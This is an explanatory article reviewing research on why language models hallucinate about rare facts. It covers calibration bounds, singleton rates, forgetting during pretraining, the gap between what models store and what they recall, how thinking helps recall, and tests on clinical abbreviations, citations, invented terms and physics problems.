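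The bound applies to base models but not to every possible assistant, because post-training can make a model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but it would predict text very poorly.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem. For a given question, the calibrated model in the proof gives that response as often as the training text does, and guesses the rest of the time. To avoid errors, it would have to give that response whenever it lacked the answer.

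Assistants could learn in post-training to decline questions when they are unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because they give no credit for declining. In one experiment, they had GPT-5 answer 4,326 factual questions twice and decline whenever its two answers disagreed. Wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, but correct answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank the version that declines lower.

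### Producing statements not seen in training

Giving up calibration is not enough to avoid falsehoods, according to Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*. They work within Kalai and Vempala's original framework, which has no questions and no "I don't know". They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements that were not in its training text. They assume that true statements are a small minority of all possible ones, and that nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. With a probability of at least 1 − η, then,

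false statements ≥ g(U) × (1 − K/(η|U|))

where g(U) is the innovation rate, |U| the number of unseen statements, and K the largest possible number of true ones. If K is 1/365 of |U|, roughly the proportion for birthdays, and η is 5%, at least 94% of the probability that the model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones. The formula contains no term for calibration. It also contains no term for the size of the corpus, so more text helps only by reducing how often the model goes beyond it.

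This argument depends mainly on the assumption that a model can't distinguish unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. That is reasonable for birthdays, but it fails for arithmetic or anything else a model could infer from what it has read.

In a small test, Das and Srivastava also trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews. They and four language models then judged whether each generated text could be a review. The share of rejected texts closely followed the share that was not in the training data. But this test mostly measures whether a text makes sense, and a coherent review can still be false. Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

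### Experiments that vary the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, and trained each model on 10,000 film records. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

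The error rate was lower than the singleton rate. The bound allows this because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. With the total fixed at 10,000, more singletons also means more distinct records to learn, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rarity from that of the amount of material.

Miao and Kearns also trained small versions of T5 and GPT-2, language models from 2019 and 2020, on 10,000 invented biographies. Again, data with fewer singletons led to faster learning and fewer false statements. They then deliberately made the models less calibrated by repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training. The smallest T5 model's rate of false statements in free text fell by about 40%, while its accuracy when asked for a particular person's details stayed roughly the same. The model more often generated the facts it was confident about, but it had not learned more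 of them.

This supports the theoretical link between calibration and errors, but repetition is not a dependable remedy. In the GPT-2 models, only early repetition reduced false statements, by 8% to 10%, while late repetition increased them.

### What one exposure does

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted invented passages into the training data of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters to find out what happens to facts that a model has been trained on. One passage described the "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart. Each step updates the model's parameters once, using a batch of 2,048 text sequences. After each step, the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the right words in sentences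 about the passage.

The probability jumped soon after each exposure, then drifted down as training continued on other text. With ten exposures, it rose in a series of jumps, each partly lost before the next. Even a clear jump may be too small to change the model's answer. Suppose the right phrase starts with a probability of 0.001 and each exposure adds 0.5 to the natural logarithm of that probability. One exposure raises the probability to only 0.0016. Even with no forgetting between exposures, it takes thirteen to raise the probability above one half.

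The share of the gain that remained fell in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps. The model therefore lost as much between 10 and 100 steps after an exposure as between 100 and 1,000. Chang and colleagues also varied the conditions:

- **Wording:** Ten identical copies produced larger jumps than ten paraphrases, but the model also forgot them faster. By the end of the experiment, the two gave similar results.
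- **Model size:** The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter one.
- **Earlier training:** A model that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one that had trained on 170 billion.
- **Batch size:** With batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048, each exposure had a larger effect, but the model forgot it much sooner.

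From these results, Chang and colleagues propose a "learnability threshold". If the model loses everything it gained from one document about a fact before it sees the next, the gains don't accumulate, and more training with the same gap between documents won't help. In a run of 50,000 steps, two documents at random positions are about 17,000 steps apart on average, while 500 documents are about 100 steps apart. This would explain why a model that sees only two documents about a fact gets almost no benefit from the second.

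The threshold is a hypothesis, because Chang and colleagues followed the models for about 2,000 steps and estimated the point of complete forgetting by extending the fitted lines. They expect the threshold to differ between kinds of facts. A low probability for the right words also doesn't prove that the model's parameters no longer store the fact.

### Why small models lose rare material

The role of model size is the subject of Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, a study by researchers at Stanford, Anthropic, Goodfire and other institutions. They begin with a standard formula for how a model's training loss L depends on its number of parameters N and the amount of training data D:

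L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated from experiments. With unlimited data, the last term disappears but the middle one remains, so a small model has a minimum loss that longer training can't reduce. In one published estimate, α is about 0.46, so a model with ten times as many parameters has a middle term 35% as large.

The formula doesn't identify what the small model fails to learn. To study that, Huang and colleagues trained simple networks on a mixture of 32 tasks, some much more frequent than others. Each task depends on several features, and a network has room for only a limited number of them. Huang and colleagues proved that the best network keeps the features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance within it.

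Suppose one task makes up 95% of the examples and another 5%, and each has features of importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. The common task's fourth feature has a utility of 0.95/16, or about 0.059, while the rare task's most important feature has a utility of only 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore uses all four for the common task. If it has room for a fifth, it uses that one for the rare task, because the common task's fifth feature has a utility of only 0.038.

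Small networks could have learned any one of the tasks alone, but training them up to ten times longer on the mixture did not reduce their loss. This is because tasks with larger remaining errors produce larger updates to the network. A wide network soon fits the common tasks well, so further examples of them change it little, and it keeps what it has learned from the rare ones. A narrow network still makes errors on the common tasks, so updates from those tasks keep overwriting the features it has learned for the rare ones.

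Huang and colleagues confirmed this by withholding a rare task for a long stretch, such as 1,280 steps, and then presenting all the missed examples together, so the total number of examples stayed the same. The narrow networks learned a little each time but lost it before the task appeared again, while the wide ones kept most of it and improved.

They then repeated the experiment with real language models. They trained OLMo models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, and inserted examples of two invented tasks. One task was to learn an arbitrary ordering of 100 tokens, and the other was to learn addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. The examples appeared at frequencies ranging from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

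Larger models learned the tasks even when examples appeared less often in training. They also solved examples they had not seen, so they had learned the rule. Spacing mattered here too. The models did worse when the researchers inserted 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in every batch, although the total was the same.

Measurements of the updates support this explanation. Huang and colleagues compared the direction of updates from ordinary text with the direction that would improve the ordering task, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The average was almost exactly 0 in the 1-billion-parameter model. In the 20-million-parameter model, it was 0.10 and varied widely between batches, so ordinary text kept disturbing the parameters used for the task.

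These results apply to rare facts only by analogy. Each invented task had 5,000 training examples of a single rule, and every example helped with the others, whereas learning one scholar's birthday doesn't help a model learn another's. Even the rarest task would appear about 5,000 times in a run of 50,000 steps, far more often than a fact found in only one or two documents. The largest model was also small by current standards.

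Competition for capacity is consistent with the results from Gottesman and colleagues' Wikipedia models, in which extra parameters hardly helped with rare facts. If a larger model uses its extra capacity for the next most useful material first, a fact that appears in only one or two documents will be among the last to benefit.

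## Do large models lack rare facts or fail to recall them?

When a model gives a wrong answer about an obscure subject, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to recall it. Most of the experiments described so far can't distinguish these cases because they score only the answer. Kandpal and colleagues, for example, described their models' errors on rare questions as a failure to learn. In February 2026, Calderon and colleagues, from Google Research and the Technion, published a test meant to distinguish the two. The strongest models they tested had stored nearly all the facts, including the rarer ones, but often could not recall them when asked.

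### Ten questions about one fact

Calderon and colleagues call storing a fact "encoding" and producing it "recall". They can't inspect the parameters of commercial models, so they infer both from the models' behaviour. Their test, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles.

One fact comes from the article on Love and Money, a Scottish band formed by three former members of Friends Again and the bassist Bobby Paterson. In the first encoding question, the model receives the article's text up to the word "bassist" and has to continue it. In the second, the model receives the same text and has to name the bassist. Calderon and colleagues count the fact as encoded if the model answers either question correctly.

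Four more questions test recall without showing the model the article's text. Two direct questions ask which bassist formed Love and Money with the three musicians from Friends Again, one in wording close to the article's and one in more casual wording. Two reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed with those musicians. The model counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

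Thirteen models from Google and OpenAI answered every question eight times, and a model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct. The models did this with and without thinking, which is text that a model generates to work on a question before answering. Only results without thinking counted towards encoding, because a model that thinks might work out the answer from other facts.

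### What the models stored and what they recalled

The table gives percentages of all facts for six of the models. "Direct recall" means the model passed all four recall questions without thinking.

| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
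| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the facts, and GPT-5 had encoded 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. Even with thinking, most of their remaining failures were on facts they had encoded.

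Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more facts but don't necessarily recall them better. Their figures for Gemma 3 partly contradict this. Direct recall rose with size, from 6% of encoded facts in the smallest model to 24% and then 47% in the larger ones. The share of all facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly also grew, from 13% to 40%, but the larger models had encoded more facts that they could fail to recall.

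### Facts from popular and unpopular pages

Calderon and colleagues compared popular facts, taken from the 20% of pages with the most views, with rare facts, taken from the 20% with the fewest. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones.

Multiplying these figures shows that little of the difference comes from storage. The model directly recalled about 84% of all popular facts and 60% of all rare ones. If it had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones and still recalled the same share of those it had encoded, the 60% would have risen only to 63%.

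This changes the older explanation of errors on rare facts, at least for the largest models. In smaller models, such as the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, encoding also differed greatly between popular and rare facts, so missing knowledge is still a good explanation for their errors. Kandpal and colleagues may well have been right about the models they tested in 2022.

Frequency still matters in the new account, because models recall rare facts less reliably even after storing them. Calderon and colleagues suggest that recall works best when a question resembles the text from which the model learned the fact. Many documents about a popular fact would word it differently and mention its parts in different orders, so a new question is more likely to resemble one of them than to resemble the single sentence that states a rare fact. They don't test this explanation directly, since they have no counts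 of how often or in what forms each fact appeared in training.

The reverse questions provide some indirect support for recall failure. A model trained on "A is B" often fails when asked what B is, a weakness called the reversal curse. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. In the multiple-choice versions, however, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine.

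Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that models store the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. However, a model that stores the link only in the original direction could also choose correctly, because once "Love and Money" appears among the options, it can check whether Bobby Paterson fits as that band's bassist. The multiple-choice result shows that the models have useful information about the fact, but not necessarily that they store it in both directions.

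### Does the test exaggerate the gap?

The scoring rules create part of the gap between encoding and recall. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of two encoding questions 99% of the time, but all four recall questions only 66% of the time. Real results aren't independent, so the effect is smaller but still considerable. GPT-5 passed all four recall questions for about 65% of the facts it had encoded and both direct questions for 83%, so dropping the reverse questions removes about half of its shortfall.

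The same rules tend to shrink the gap in encoding between popular and rare facts and widen the gap in recall. This makes the contrast between the 5-point encoding gap and the 21-point recall gap less clear than it looks, although the recall gap is too large to ignore.

The encoding test may also be too easy. The article's text, typically about 100 words long, gives the model many clues, and a strong model might infer the missing words without having stored them. Calderon and colleagues tried to select facts that the text doesn't give away, and the smallest Gemma model's score of 14% suggests that weak models mostly can't guess them. They also repeated the analysis with a much stricter threshold, requiring every gradable answer to be right, and still found encoding nearly complete in the strongest models. This rules out lucky guesses, but a model that could reliably infer the answers would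 still pass.

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models can sometimes complete texts that were not in their training data, where a text counts as included if it shares even one sequence of a chosen number of tokens with that data. A correct completion therefore does not prove that the model trained on that passage. A model may also have memorised the wording of a paragraph without learning the fact in a form it can use elsewhere, and whether that counts as a stored fact is partly a matter of definition.

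The choice of facts probably matters most for the question of rarity. All of them come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which developers are likely to train on and other websites often copy. Calderon and colleagues also dropped facts if a Google search didn't give one clear answer, which favours well-documented ones. So even the facts in the "rare" group are far more prominent than a birthday mentioned in one obituary.

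Page views are also only a rough proxy for frequency in the training data. Calderon and colleagues expect a direct count to show a stronger pattern. That is plausible, but a direct count could show a larger gap in encoding as well as in recall.

### Other ways to find unspoken answers

Experiments that don't rely on Wikipedia passages also support the idea that models store answers they don't give. *Inside-Out* (2025) compares what models encode with what they express, and describes an extreme case in which a model "perfectly knows" an answer but is very unlikely to generate it even once in repeated attempts.

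In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. They left out questions with single-token answers. On three sets of English questions, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token lowered accuracy, so the improvement didn't come simply from starting the answer for the model.

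The first token also gives the model information, since a start such as "Bobby" leaves far fewer names to choose from. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct starts with wrong ones of the same type to which the model had given about the same probability. Models continued the correct starts more confidently, even when these weren't among their own top choices, which suggests that they recognised something about the answer. But they could rarely find the correct start on their own. Supplying the correct first token fixed about two-thirds of errors when that token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but less than a third when it had ranked below the thousandth.

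Post-training can make some of these answers easier to reach. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded correct answers to one set of questions and tested the model on others, after removing any test question about a fact in the training set. Accuracy rose by about 27% on average in relative terms. On Natural Questions, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved from 30% to 46%.

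Before this training, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question. Among the questions a model first got wrong, training fixed about 52% of those whose correct answer had appeared 9 to 16 times in the samples, but only 6% to 13% of those whose correct answer had never appeared. Given up to 256 attempts, the original models could usually produce the facts that training had made accessible. Training thus mostly raised the probability of answers the models could already produce.

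On PopQA, which asks mostly about obscure subjects, the three main models' scores rose from 17–24% to 22–31%. Better recall may not explain all of this gain. Ordinary training on example questions and answers, without rewards, improved PopQA scores almost as much, although it did little for Llama on Natural Questions. PopQA asks the same kinds of question about many people and things, so the models may have partly learned which answers are common for each kind.

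### Why thinking helps

In Calderon and colleagues' test, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models with built-in thinking had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and less than 20% of those they hadn't encoded. With thinking, Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts rose by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, which narrowed the gap between the two from about 21 points to 12.5. For GPT-5, the gap between direct and reverse questions narrowed from 9 points to 2.

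Models with built-in thinking became more consistent when they used it, giving the correct answer in a larger share of attempts. Greater variety in their answers would not produce that, so thinking does not help them just by giving them more chances to hit on the right answer. The Gemma models, which Calderon and colleagues only prompted to reason step by step, became less consistent. For most of the Gemma models and for GPT-4.1-mini, thinking also did not narrow the popularity gap. The benefit for rare facts may therefore depend on training a model to think, although these models differ in other ways too.

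*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated why thinking helps models answer questions that need no chain of reasoning. It used 1,000 difficult factual questions from a checked version of SimpleQA and 1,000 simple questions about people and things from EntityQuestions. Thinking helped no more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones, so breaking a problem into parts didn't explain the improvement.

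Replacing the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, raised accuracy over no thinking from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single copy of the phrase helped less. The extra tokens seem to let the model do more computation before it answers, even if the text itself carries no information. Filler never quite matched real thinking, and performance on SimpleQA declined once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

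The rest of the improvement seems to come from the facts that a model mentions while thinking. Without thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash incorrectly named "Jitari Malla" as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then removed the fact that gave away the answer from this list and supplied the rest to the model with thinking turned off. It answered correctly again, but when given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. The example is a little unusual because finding the tenth king involves counting, but across both sets of questions, lists of related facts helped more than filler of similar length.

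Related facts can also mislead a model, because it generates them from the same unreliable memory. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each piece of thinking. On EntityQuestions, final answers were correct 71.1% of the time when all the checked facts were true, and 32.2% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared repeated attempts at the same question. False facts still went with fewer correct answers, though the difference looks much smaller. The facts related to an obscure subject are often obscure too, so thinking may be riskier on the questions where a model most needs help.

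Training can also help models use thinking to recall facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that thinking raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from 45.2% to 60.1% on TriviaQA. Reinforcement learning on TriviaQA questions raised it further, to 70.0%. The trained model's thinking was slightly longer and often reached the correct answer sooner, but it is hard to tell from reading that thinking what had improved.

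### Facts rarer than Wikipedia's

The closest evidence on facts from a single document comes from Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*. They searched the public training corpus of the OLMo 2 models for people, things and concepts whose names appeared exactly once, and generated multiple-choice questions from the passages that mentioned them. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.6% on these questions and 86.5% on questions about frequent names, while the 32-billion-parameter model scored 68.2% and 92.2%.

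Models therefore seem to retain something from very rare material, although some of the score may come from ruling out implausible options. Picking the right answer from four options is also much easier than producing it. The small rise in probability that Chang and colleagues measured after one exposure could make the right option more likely than the other three but still far too unlikely for the model to generate without seeing the options.

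Ye and colleagues go further and argue that the models had encoded most of these facts. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to separate correct from incorrect answers, and it scored about 84% on the rare questions for the 7-billion-parameter model. The classifier's score does not measure the share of facts a model has stored, since for the 32-billion-parameter model it was 84% on rare names and only 72% on frequent ones, even though that model answered 92% of the questions about frequent names correctly. The result is compatible with the models storing facts they fail to recall, but it is weak evidence for how many such facts there are.

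Results on harder questions suggest that many facts are either missing from the models or stored in a way that current methods can't retrieve. Yang and colleagues' reinforcement learning helped on the other datasets, but the three main models still scored only about 4% to 5% on SimpleQA. Ma and Hewitt's trained model went from 3.5% to 4.1%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. These models are fairly small and almost never generate the correct answer before training, so training has few correct answers to reward.

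Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models, including much larger ones, on facts at seven levels of obscurity. The most obscure level includes questions about the work of computer scientists whose papers have only 10 to 50 citations. Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters raised overall accuracy by about 16 percentage points, but accuracy on the most obscure level by only about 2. The median model scored about 8% on that level and the strongest scored 22% to 28%, though Li notes that some of these correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

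Li also compared 30 models with and without thinking. Thinking helped most at the third and fourth levels and not at all at the seventh, though individual models differed. At the sixth level, it raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a very large open model, from 16.5% to 46.4%, so thinking can help with quite obscure facts if the model has stored them.

Li interprets the results as a limit on storage, since a model can't work out an arbitrary fact by reasoning if it hasn't stored it. The test supports this only in part. Li assigned questions to levels according to which of six reference models could answer them, and the seventh level contains questions that even the strongest of the six got wrong, so low scores there are partly due to how the questions were selected. Li's test also has no equivalent of the passage-completion questions, so it can't show how many failures involve facts that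 a model has stored but can't recall.

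## Does rarity hurt technical questions in the same way?

Most of the facts in the experiments so far concern people, places and creative works, and a model can rarely state them unless it has stored them. Only some technical questions depend on recall in this way. A model has to recall that "HKS" in a hospital note means the heel-knee-shin test, a check of coordination, because nobody could work that out from first principles. But it can use a formula found in thousands of textbooks to calculate how long a stone takes to fall 23.7 metres, even if no document mentions a fall of exactly that height.

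Kalai and Vempala's distinction between arbitrary and systematic facts also applies to technical questions. Rarity should make recalled answers less reliable, much as it does for birthdays. It should matter less for derived answers, provided the principles behind them are widely taught. Many questions require recall and derivation. For example, someone who asks how to speed up a slow database needs both the exact name of a setting and reasoning about what makes the database slow.

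### Abbreviations in hospital notes

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, tested whether models could recall the meanings of 100 abbreviations from one hospital's discharge notes. They wrote questions with very little context so that models couldn't infer the meanings. CASI, an older question set, allows more context. For example, one of its notes might mention an "Enterocutaneous fistula" and later an "EC fistula", which reveals what "EC" stands for.

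Counting relevant documents is tricky for abbreviations, because "CA" can mean cancer or California. Jia and colleagues counted the documents that contain both an abbreviation and its expansion, had GPT-4o read up to 500 of them, and multiplied the count by the share that used the clinical meaning. For the hospital abbreviations, they made a second estimate from all documents containing the abbreviation, since a page may use "fx" for "fracture" without spelling it out. They kept the larger estimate.

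The table gives some of their estimates for Dolma, an open corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens, beside the number of times each abbreviation occurs in the hospital's notes.

| Abbreviation | Meaning | Documents in Dolma | Uses in hospital notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HKS | heel-knee-shin test | 1 | 6,457 |
| AVSS | afebrile, vital signs stable | 12 | 10,766 |
| EOMI | extraocular movements intact | 875 | 179,351 |
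| AFIB | atrial fibrillation | 111,475 | 82,950 |
| GBM | glioblastoma | 204,479 | 1,824 |

Across all 100 abbreviations, the rank correlation between the two counts was only 0.15. A doctor who reads "AVSS" every day has no reason to think it's obscure, but it rarely appears on the public web.

Models did better on abbreviations with more relevant documents. On CASI, the rank correlation between the estimated number of relevant documents and accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.72, depending on the model and the corpus. The correlation was 0.44 to 0.66 with raw counts, which include documents where the abbreviation has an unrelated meaning, such as California. Jia and colleagues found a similar pattern for the hospital abbreviations but did not report a correlation.

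Larger models did better on the rare terms. Meta's open LLaMA models answered 54% of the hospital questions correctly at 7 billion parameters and 71% at 65 billion. The newer Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, reached 83%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024, reached 96% and was the only general-purpose model to get "AVSS" right. Its training data is secret, so its lead could come from better learning of rare material, more documents that contain these abbreviations, or both.

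Some evidence suggests that more exposure helps. A 13-billion-parameter model scored 61%, and MeLLaMA, a version that other researchers had trained further on medical papers and hospital notes, scored 84%. MeLLaMA did especially well on abbreviations that are common in notes but rare online. Its extra training text included notes from the database that supplied the test abbreviations, so the comparison is a good test of exposure, though a poor one of medical knowledge in general.

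The exceptions on CASI suggest that competition between meanings matters too. The smallest LLaMA model correctly read "PAC" as "post anesthesia care" 60% of the time, although only about 25 documents support that meaning. It never read "SA" as "saturation", which about 2,100 documents support, and even the largest version did so only 25% of the time. "SA" can stand for many things, so even that many documents may leave only a weak link between it and "saturation". The surrounding notes may also have made some abbreviations easier to interpret than others.

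### References and function names

Nobody can derive a paper's page numbers either. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1, without web search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with at least one wrong detail, and 17 matched no known paper.

Niimi used Google Scholar citation counts as a stand-in for how often a reference appears in training text. For 81 references to real papers, he used a program to score how close the generated version was in meaning to the correct one. The correlation between this score and the logarithm of the citation count was 0.75. One reference scored 0.80 despite having invented co-authors and the wrong journal, volume and page numbers, so a high score doesn't mean a reference is correct.

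Accuracy on titles and first authors improved steadily from fairly low citation counts, while co-authors and journals were mostly wrong below about 1,000 citations. This makes sense if blog posts and lecture notes usually give only a paper's title and first author, and the other details appear mainly in formal reference lists.

The year of publication showed no relation to citations. Niimi suggests that the model guesses a plausible year for the topic. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt was for "recent" papers and included a sample entry dated 2023. Niimi prints four faulty references alongside the originals, and all four give the year as 2023, though none of the original papers came out that year.

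Niimi also proposes that the model reproduces references almost word for word when the cited paper has more than 1,248 citations. That number is the lowest count in a cluster of nearly perfect references, and the model still made errors on some papers well above it. A reference to a paper with 12,218 citations had the wrong year, journal and page numbers. Another combined the author names from a paper with 19,612 citations with a title that seems to blend that paper with survey articles on the same subject. Frequency doesn't prevent this kind of error, because the sources the model mixes up are all common.

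The model also chose which papers to list, and half of its choices had more than about 800 citations, so the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary papers with ten citations.

Programmers see the same problem with the names of functions, the ready-made pieces of code that a program can use. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) tested four small code models on 200 snippets. On average, the models invented 12.75% of function calls when the code needed a public library, and 85.25% when it needed functions from an internal Huawei project. The internal names were presumably absent from the training text, so a model could only guess them or find them in the code it was given.

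### Terms that do not exist

Testing models on very rare terms is hard because someone has to establish the right answers. Jung and Gonen (2026) avoided this in *PHANTOMBENCH* by inventing more than 60,000 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", from parts of real ones and keeping only those with no match in Dolma. Any information a model gives about such a term counts as a hallucination.

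The six models that Jung and Gonen tested most fully were wrong 16% of the time when asked whether an invented term existed. When asked what the term meant, which implies that the term is real, they supplied a meaning 33% of the time. Averaged over several kinds of question, error rates ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Gemma 3 12B. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger commercial model from 2025, accepted only 3% of the invented technical terms as real when asked if they existed, but defined 35% of them when asked what they meant.

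Jung and Gonen also asked about real terms to test whether invented terms can stand in for rare ones. They compared how often models declined to answer across 64 combinations of model, question type and set of terms. Rates for invented terms correlated at 0.755 with rates for real terms that had at most 15 matches in Dolma, but at only 0.322 with rates for real terms that had at least 500.

This supports using invented terms to study when models admit ignorance, but they can't replace a test of accuracy on rare terms, because declining is the right response to an invented term but a missed answer for a real one. Some of the correlation also arises because certain models decline more often whatever the question. And a few of the invented terms have meanings a reader could guess. "Levamisole dermatitis", for example, would naturally be a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole. A model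 that defines it may be working out a meaning from the parts, which would be sensible if the term were real.

### Unpublished physics problems

If rarity alone caused errors, models should fail on problems whose answers nobody has published. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 such problems from specialists in many areas of theoretical physics. A world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one, and experts in neighbouring fields would need considerably longer. Each problem has a definite answer that is hard to guess.

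GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that could search the web and write and run its own programs, solved 49 of the 50 problems. The remaining problem, which was worded slightly imprecisely, asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and none of the five models tested solved it. The researchers at first marked several of Astra's other answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions. Progress has been fast. In February 2025, Chung, Gao and colleagues reported in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* that the best models failed to solve most of the benchmark's research-level problems.

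So the rarity of a question does not by itself predict failure. The problems had new answers, but Chandra and colleagues describe them as "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist applies known techniques to a new case. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that the published answer no longer helped.

These derivations also depend on recall. Without web search, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each still solved 46 problems, although many require detailed formulas from the research literature. For one problem, a human would have to look up a particular paper to understand the notation. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the literature. The evidence is indirect, since a strong model may rederive some formulas, and a formula from a specialist paper often reappears in later papers that build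 on it. The researchers also supplied key references for a few problems. But the result fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that the strongest models store much more than older experiments suggested.

Each model attempted each problem only once under each condition, so differences of a few problems mean little. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that answers leaked that way.

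Weaker models did much worse. With web search, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34 problems, and the open models DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3 solved 27 and 21. One problem about black holes adapts a published calculation from five dimensions to four, which means changing the equations. Gemini and GLM had relevant text but used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, so they answered the question discussed in the text instead of the one the researchers had asked.

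### Ciphers and the pull of likely text

An older series of experiments studied this bias towards familiar material with tasks that need almost no knowledge. In *Embers of autoregression* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues asked models to decode shift ciphers, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". The decoding rule is simple and works equally well for any message.

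GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" It decoded 13% correctly when the answer was a jumble of words, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output)

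The first factor is how well the output fits the coded message, and the second is how likely the output is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, the fit is zero for every wrong answer, so the likelihood of the text makes no difference. A language model estimates the fit imprecisely, so the likelihood of the text has some influence.

In one example, the correct output was "their names were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 replaced "chanted" with "changed". Suppose the model estimates the fit with the cipher text at 0.90 for "chanted" and 0.05 for "changed", but "changed" is 50 times as likely in that sentence. Multiplying fit by relative likelihood gives 0.90 for "chanted" and 2.50 for "changed", so the model would give "changed" a probability of about 74%, even though the fit strongly favoured "chanted".

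The rarity of the task had a separate effect. People online often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and it appears over 100 times as often in web text as a shift of 12. Shifts of 1 and 3 are also fairly common. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on those three shifts and less than 3% on each of the other 22, although these are no harder for someone who knows the method. On one message with a shift of 10, it produced Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Models also did better at converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

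The probability of the input mattered much less, except when McCoy and colleagues asked for the birthdays of public figures, where it strongly affected accuracy. They had predicted this exception because a model has to recall a birthday rather than derive it. This is some of the most direct evidence that rarity affects recalled and derived answers differently.

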